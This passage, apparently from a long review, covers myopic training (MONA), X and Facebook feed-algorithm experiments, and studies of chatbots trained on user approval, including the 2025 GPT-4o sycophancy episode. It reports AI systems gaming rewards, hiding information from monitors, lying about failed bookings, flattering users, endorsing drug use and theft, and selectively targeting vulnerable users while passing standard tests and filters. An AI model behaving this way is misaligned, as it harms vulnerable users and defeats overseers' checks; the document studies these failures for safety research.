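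MONA can be useful even if the overseer isn't a perfect planner. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the future reward an expert would collect after the agent's action, the agent collects at least as much reward as the expert, and so is optimal if the expert is. This result concerns the reward as written, which may still differ from what the designers want.

MONA scored lower than ordinary training in the loan experiment. The applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time, and MONA scored about that, roughly the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent hid nationality in the summary and got a nearly perfect score. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but MONA's hardly changed. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality could not have told the two agents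 apart, because both had penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the Camera Dropbox grid, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating. In practice, designers would have to find that horizon without seeing all the cheating.

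### What the overseer knows

MONA's protection depends largely on how the overseer decides what to approve, since approval based on outcomes can undo it. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer bases approval on how useful they predict the action will be if the agent carries on.

The overseer might also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but that can bring the problem back. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases approval on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer approved a recommender's items based on how long users later stayed subscribed, the recommender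 would again have an incentive to change users' tastes.

Heath proposes recommenders as a further test of MONA. A short horizon seems well suited to preventing slow changes in users' tastes, but the hard part is designing an approval signal that measures value to the user instead of engagement. Heath's experiments found no cheating, but this gives little reassurance because the agent failed at almost everything, which left it little opportunity to cheat, and Heath ran most configurations only once.

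A short horizon doesn't guarantee good long-term behaviour either, because an agent can still adopt a harmful strategy if the early steps happen to look good. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent earns 91 by planning one step ahead and −91 by planning two, so extending the horizon does not always increase the total reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that, under weak conditions, sufficiently long horizons always create incentives to influence people, but that shortening the horizon can create different ones.

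MONA also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognize. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, when developers could still catch and correct most cheating, and presented it as preparation for more capable systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents.

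This training doesn't remove incentives within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A chatbot rated on one reply at a time can raise its score by agreeing with a user who is wrong.

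## X's feed algorithm and the views of its users

Simulated users change their tastes by rules that researchers wrote. To test whether a real feed changes people's views, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X then let every user choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm to reorder these posts, hide some and add others from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers could therefore pay people to stay on one tab or the other without X's cooperation.

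### Switching the algorithm on and off

The polling company YouGov recruited US users who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

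The study was in effect two experiments, because people started on different feeds. Comparing those who switched feeds with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed. The table shows both effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

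| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
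| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the first five effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant at the 5% level. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

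Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions on current events change more easily than these loyalties. Their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

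### The follow list

The algorithm moved people's views to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. This half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. The 95% confidence interval for the combined attitudes, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal as large as the original shift of 0.12 lies well outside it.

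To explain these results, Gauthier and colleagues examined what people saw and whom they followed. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%, respectively. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely, although liberal posts were more common in both.

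The researchers also collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The increase was clearest for conservative activists, and follows of liberal accounts did not change significantly. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

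These follow lists determine what the chronological feed contains. Gauthier and colleagues therefore compared the two groups' chronological feeds, using the feed that people on the algorithm would have seen had they switched tabs. After seven weeks, conservative accounts wrote about 24% of the posts in the algorithm group's chronological feeds, 9 percentage points more than the roughly 15% in the other group's. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points), but it is about three times the difference in conservative content between one person's two feeds. Most of the algorithm's effect on what a person reads may therefore come through the follow list, which stays in place when the person changes tabs.

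The follow list is part of the state that the algorithm changed. A user who turns the algorithm off gets a chronological feed of accounts that the algorithm helped lead them to follow, so this feed does not show what they would have read if they had never used the algorithm.

This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly. Someone who has changed their mind about Ukraine may simply keep the new opinion, whatever they read afterwards. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest, for instance by wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics left the results much the same, but it could not adjust for personality. Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. A press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences*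 (2026), describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed, but that is an inference from two different groups of people.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment found otherwise, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on users' political views. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that, on Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the users' political knowledge,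 polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

Other experiments in the same project, a collaboration between academics and Facebook's owner Meta, had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another, which cut the content people saw from sources sharing their politics by about a third and found no change in any of its eight measures of attitudes.

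These findings are compatible with those from X because Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave an algorithm they already use. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they tested this on X. In the years before 2020, the algorithm may have helped Facebook users find friends, pages and groups whose posts a chronological feed would still show them. Gauthier and colleagues had no data on whether this happened on Facebook, so it remains unknown.

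The two experiments also emphasized different outcomes. Guess and colleagues reported mainly on polarization and knowledge, whereas the X experiment found effects on opinions about particular policies and events. Both measured affective polarization and found no effect on it.

Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely provide some further support for the follow-list explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow there. Gauthier and colleagues point to a study in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In a 2020 study, deactivation reduced net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

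However, affective polarization can change over such short periods. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser-based method to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moving these up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party. The null result for X's own algorithm may therefore be due as much to the mix of posts it promoted as to the stability of people's feelings about the parties.

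Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) also criticize the Meta experiment itself in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and these changes affected the comparison group, which was still using the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. Their criticism most seriously weakens the finding that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less directly, because the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made more restrictive.

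### Posts that people argue with

An engagement score can also favour posts that users object to. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 US users of X in late 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. The researchers could then compare the values users reported with those in the posts the algorithm selected from accounts they had chosen to follow.

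A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. The rank correlation between people's own values and those in all the posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, but the correlation between their own values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

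Replies offer a possible explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and those that Democrats replied to were slightly at odds with their values on average. X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, if nothing else counted, a post with a 2% chance of a reply (a score of 0.54) would outrank a post with a 50% chance of a like (0.50). A reply written in anger counts as much as one written in agreement, so the score does not distinguish between them, just as the sensor could not distinguish a clean floor from a rug.

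Epstein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which users reply to posts they dislike, the algorithm learns to show more such posts, and users reply again. They have not run a causal test of this loop. Their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies make up only 6.8% of engagement. In an interview for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), Epstein said the partisan gap might arise because X carries more right-wing content or because Democrats more often reply to posts they disagree with.

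Users' own judgements of their feeds suggest the same. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people only slightly preferred the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm over those in a chronological feed. They were less likely to prefer the political posts it chose, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side.

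None of this shows that anyone's values changed, since Epstein and colleagues measured values only once. A Democrat who spends an evening arguing with conservative posts may be as liberal afterward as before. That would fit the previous year's X experiment, in which Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The opinions that did change were those of people more likely to welcome conservative posts.

Epstein's group has also built a browser extension that reranks feeds by the values users say they hold. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein warns that this reranking could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

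### What people write

The algorithm may also affect people who post. Clementson (2026) argues in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that ranking by engagement rewards some messages and writers learn which ones spread, gradually changing what is available for everyone to read. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks received far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. Showing that this affects what politicians post would also require evidence that they attack more because of the added engagement.

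The feed experiments could not have detected such an effect, because they randomly assigned only readers, and both groups read posts from the same pool of writers. If years of ranking had made all political posts angrier, the chronological group would have read angrier posts too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the change. Iyer similarly cautions that people with chronological feeds in the Meta experiment still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked. To measure the effect on writers, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities and wait for people to adapt.

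The algorithm also causes auto-induced distributional shift when its rankings change what people write, because it then learns from posts that those rankings encouraged. This can happen even if no reader's opinions or tastes change.

### Whether the algorithm gained by moving views

The algorithmic feed in the X experiment raised engagement and changed political views, but the experiment does not show that the algorithm changed views in order to raise engagement. The change in views may have been a side effect of raising engagement. If activists' posts attract many likes and replies, a system that ranks posts by expected engagement will promote them, and they will persuade some readers. The myopic recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation changed users' tastes in this way, without any reward for doing so.

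To show that X's algorithm had an incentive to change users' views, researchers would have to show that people whose views changed then engaged more than they otherwise would have, which Gauthier and colleagues did not measure. Showing that the algorithm had learned to exploit this incentive would be even harder, because Kasirzadeh and Evans's test requires users whose views cannot change, who can exist only in a simulation.

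From what outsiders know, the system seems to have a fairly short horizon. Epstein and colleagues describe feed algorithms of this kind as ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted interactions, so a post doesn't rank higher for changing a user's opinion in a way that would increase interactions next month. But Twitter ran internal tests of how much time people spent with different feeds. If engineers keep whichever version does best in tests that last for weeks, they might select versions that change users in profitable ways, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. No published evidence shows that this has happened at X.

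The direction of the shift does not settle the matter either. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects may depend on its owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had owned the platform for more than six months when their study began. But they also cite Huszár and colleagues, who found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

### A feed without profiling

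The EU's Digital Services Act lets users turn off personalization on large platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Platforms often provide this option as a chronological feed of followed accounts. The law does not require them to make it the default.

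If the results from X carry over to Europe, the option protects people who use it from the start much better than people who switch to it later. On X, users who stayed on the chronological feed avoided the shift in views, while those who switched to it from the algorithmic feed kept their opinions and their follow lists. A regulator who wanted the option to undo past influence would have to address the follow list as well. Platforms could, for example, mark the accounts that a user first found through a recommendation and offer to remove them together. Nobody has tested whether that would change anyone's views, and many users would probably want to keep those accounts.

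A chronological feed can also be better or worse than the algorithm in other ways. On X, it more than doubled the share of posts from news organizations. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased content from untrustworthy sources, though Meta's emergency changes make the size of that increase uncertain. On both platforms, its readers still see posts by people who may be writing to rank well in the algorithmic feed.

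Bagchi and colleagues see more promise in using the Act to let independent researchers audit platforms, which they say it could do if governments enforce it properly. They also want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. There is still no public record of the timing or effects of most of Meta's 63 changes. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their seven-week study without their knowing.

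## A chatbot trained on its users' approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A company can train the model on these ratings, making replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. It then releases the new version, collects new ratings and repeats the process. The ratings cost the company nothing, and training on them could make the chatbot suit each user better.

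Companies have more often relied on paid annotators than on users. The annotators compare two replies to the same message, but a user usually rates one reply without seeing an alternative. Training on thumbs ratings therefore requires a method that can learn from single replies. One such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of good or bad for each reply.

A score based on approval is state-based because it measures what the user thinks of a reply just after reading it. The reply helps to produce that opinion. A correct answer can win approval, but so can flattery or a comforting falsehood.

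Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call users gameable if a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The best-known result of gameable feedback is sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge their replies to make the replies seem better without improving them. Williams and colleagues distinguish this kind of gaming, which exploits an existing flaw in how people rate replies, from tampering, which would change a person's preferences or values more deeply and lastingly.

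### Four kinds of conversation

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for the conversations, and no training run used the same one twice. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from their point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

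In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation, such as gambling or drinking, and approve of replies that support giving in to it. The trained chatbot told a chef who had survived an overdose that a little heroin before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It also encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to sell medicine from her pharmacy, and advised her on how to hide the theft.

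In the booking setting, the chatbot used a booking tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error message. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, to carry on as if there had been no error, or to talk the user out of wanting the booking.

In the third setting, users seek advice because they are unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping a dose of the drug that stops their body from rejecting a transplanted organ. A model estimates from the chatbot's reply how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead report a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to take them, so it changed what users did as well as what they thought of its replies.

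In the fourth setting, users ask political questions that hint at their own views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view. It told one user that violence was absolutely necessary in politics and praised Stalin for getting results.

The average ratings rose in all four settings:

| Setting | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 |
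| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

These figures measure the simulated users' satisfaction, not the quality of the replies. Ratings by a separate judge model showed that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The original chatbot had behaved well in almost every case, apart from some of its advice on actions. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trained the model to copy only the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly. Williams and colleagues therefore attribute the harmful behaviour to the feedback rather than the particular training method.

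Some of the behaviors carried over to settings where the chatbot had no training. The chatbot trained to advise on actions also lied about bookings. Its average rating in the booking setting was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model.

The therapy and political conversations lasted only one reply, so these failures did not require a long horizon. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But training over longer horizons was unstable, so this result is weak evidence about what a chatbot would learn with a better training method.

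### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people in therapy would probably rate hard truths higher than encouragement of a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Gameable users approved of replies that endorsed the harmful behaviour, and the others approved of replies that helped them resist it.

A chatbot that cannot tell the two apart usually does badly by endorsing harm. When the researchers tested the chatbot they had trained only on gameable users, its average rating from the other users was 1.42, compared with 6.79 for the original model. These ratings give a rough idea of when endorsement pays. If $p$ is the probability that a user is gameable, endorsing the harmful behaviour earns a higher expected rating when

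$$8.61p + 1.42(1-p) > 4.30p + 6.79(1-p),$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 0.55. If only 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs strong evidence about the user it is talking to. A clue would have to be about 61 times as common among gameable users as among the others to raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.55.

The chatbot in the experiment had clues that strong. Before each conversation, it received notes about the user, like those a commercial chatbot might keep in its memory. Notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while notes on other users suggested that they made their own decisions. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with the rest.

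Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife. Both versions send the same message asking for help, and only the character traits in the notes differ. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible Mateo to yell at his staff and family more often.

The average rating from gameable users rose from 4.30 to 6.50, and the average from the others rose from 6.79 to 7.14. In a population where 2% of users are gameable, the overall average therefore rises from 6.74 to 7.13. Nearly nine-tenths of that increase comes from users whom the chatbot treated well. A company that watched only the overall average would see a modest improvement and no sign of the harm.

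In a blog post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that whether a chatbot learns to target gameable users probably depends on the number of examples from them, not on their share of the data. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training text. On this view, a chatbot with more users could learn to target a smaller minority of them.

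The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other clues. In one version, the notes differed only in hints about the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than in the original version. In another version, there were no notes and both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by the user's response to its first reply. It then behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

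Half the users in these extra experiments were gameable. By the calculation above, a clue therefore needs to be only about 1.25 times as common among gameable users as among other users to make endorsement worthwhile. The experiments show that the chatbot can use arbitrary or indirect clues, but they don't show that faint clues would be enough if only 2% of users were gameable.

### Why standard tests missed it

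Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem changes when the user expresses an opinion or claims to have written it. Higher scores are worse:

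| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original model on the test questions. The questions contained no sign that the user was gameable, so they did not trigger the targeted behaviour. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. An attacker usually plants a backdoor, but this one came from ordinary training on ratings.

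Targeting can't explain all of the results. The chatbot trained only on gameable users had no other users to treat well during training, yet its scores rose only modestly. Changing a quiz answer to agree with a user is very different from endorsing theft, so a test for one may not detect the other.

A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would work if they included the traits of gameable users. One of the researchers guessed that this would produce much more sycophantic and toxic answers. The researcher thought a company could afford to run such tests on the notes it keeps about each user, but that they would probably miss some of the harmful behaviour.

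### Safety data and a filter

Two remedies seemed promising. In the first, Williams and colleagues mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Harm fell only slightly in some settings, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, the added data gave the chatbot the best test scores in the table above, but the chatbot remained about as harmful in conversations as it would have been without that data.

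The second remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and their benefits did not add up when they were combined.

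The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognized most harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers think this happened because, among the conversations the judge accepted, those that leaned slightly towards endorsing the user's plan got better ratings. The chatbot learned to lean the same way and went further than any of its training examples. By the end of training in the therapy setting, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. So a model can still learn to be harmful from a dataset with every harmful reply removed.

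In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users instead, and the judge did not recognize this as a problem. One user wanted a weekend pass to an international film festival and was a little worried about reading subtitles. The filtered chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that its search had failed. The judge could see the tool's error message, and the judge's instructions described hiding errors from the user as a form of deception, but this did not help much.

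In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the paper, Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole. Removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive in place, and another kind appears that may be harder to detect. The filter was more useful for screening finished replies. In the therapy and political settings, where it could recognize most of the harm, a company could use it to block replies before users saw them.

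The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had never done in training. It occasionally wrote that it was exploiting the user's weaknesses. Far more often, it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one test, it wrote in the scratchpad that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine, but it still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts.

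### The simulated users

The users were simulated, and the researchers built approval of harmful advice into the simulation. In the therapy setting, for example, they wrote in the instructions for rating replies to some overspenders that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to fail every time, or for harmful actions always to turn out well in the short term.

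They answer that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users rate replies this way. Some people like replies that confirm their opinions. Others rate a reply before its bad effects appear, or cannot see what the chatbot has done. A few may reward harmful replies on purpose. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real annotators about facts and code. They expect users to be easier to game than annotators, because a chatbot normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it cannot target that person's weaknesses.

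This is a good answer to the objection that most people would not reward such advice, but it doesn't show how often the problem would occur. The simulated gameable users approved of harmful endorsement every time. Real people rate few replies and are less consistent, so a chatbot might need many more examples to learn to target them. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. But there are only a handful of such cases, and nobody has shown that this training caused them.

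The researchers thought it would be costly and possibly unethical to test the theory directly by repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's approval and watching for harm. A few months after they published their results, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on its users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied.

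OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift larger.

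This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings. The episode fits the theory that training on approval produces sycophancy, but it does not isolate the cause. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened generally.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of them tracked sycophancy as a condition for launch. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

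The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on users' approval, the same measure used in training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattery was easy to notice because it affected so many people. Harm to a small minority would have been harder to see, though 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would be ten million people.

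The company then added tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' judgement and to let some users try certain versions early and comment on them.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and in it OpenAI promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help with advice that people like at first and regret a week later. But it also lengthens the horizon, so the chatbot, like the recommender in the two-item example, could gain from lasting changes in its users, such as greater dependence on it.

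### Sycophancy in 2026

Researchers are still working out where sycophancy comes from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces it from data on people's preferences to the tailoring of replies to individual users, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) looks for the training stage at which it appears. Training on preferences is a leading suspected cause. The second paper cites a formal result that optimizing a model against a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data. It also cites evidence of sycophancy in models that had not yet had this training, although an attempt to find it in OpenAI's models failed.

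Companies can train a sycophantic chatbot without using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Many use a reward model, which learns from people's past choices how to score new replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour a wrong answer because the user suggested it. On questions that the models otherwise got right, they switched to the user's wrong answer 12% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. In those cases, a chatbot trained on the scores is rewarded more for agreeing with the user's mistake than for correcting it.

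The same paper tried to remove the bias by finding and cancelling the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates agreement from disagreement. The results were inconsistent. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of switching on one set of questions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but in another model of the same size, the rate on maths questions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

Sycophancy also extends beyond factual mistakes. *Locating Sycophancy* describes a study in which 11 language models sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user was on. The models also protected the user's self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average, and the preference datasets rewarded this behaviour. In another study the paper describes, an objection swayed models more when it came as the user's next message than when the models judged both positions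 side by side.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for people's well-being, argues that labels rewarding affirmation teach a model to confuse emotional support with agreement. It cites reports of chatbots repeatedly confirming delusions that frightened the people who had them. The paper notes that such replies tend to score well in evaluations too short to show how months of them affect a person.

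## What repeated conversation does to what people want

A chatbot can gain by changing its users only if conversation changes them. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, so their experiments could not test whether it does. Other researchers have asked real people to talk with chatbots, for periods from a few minutes to a month, and then measured what they liked, valued and planned to do.

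### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push its replies towards a chosen trait. A multiplier sets the strength of the push. At +1, the chatbot joked, described feelings and experiences as its own, and expressed personal interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal.

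The researchers used steering because users can persuade a chatbot to drop written instructions, though instructions would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for the strongly steered model.

The main experiment began with 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five settings between −1 and +1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, or 20 sessions. In a separate study, the researchers gave 1,506 other people a single session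 and surveyed them again a month later.

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and how helpful the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm settings (above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (below zero), but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm settings and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold ones more engaging. People found the two equally helpful throughout.

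Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a warmth of +0.5 and lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28. If the same pattern holds for those models, a company could have raised all three measures by making its chatbot a little warmer.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

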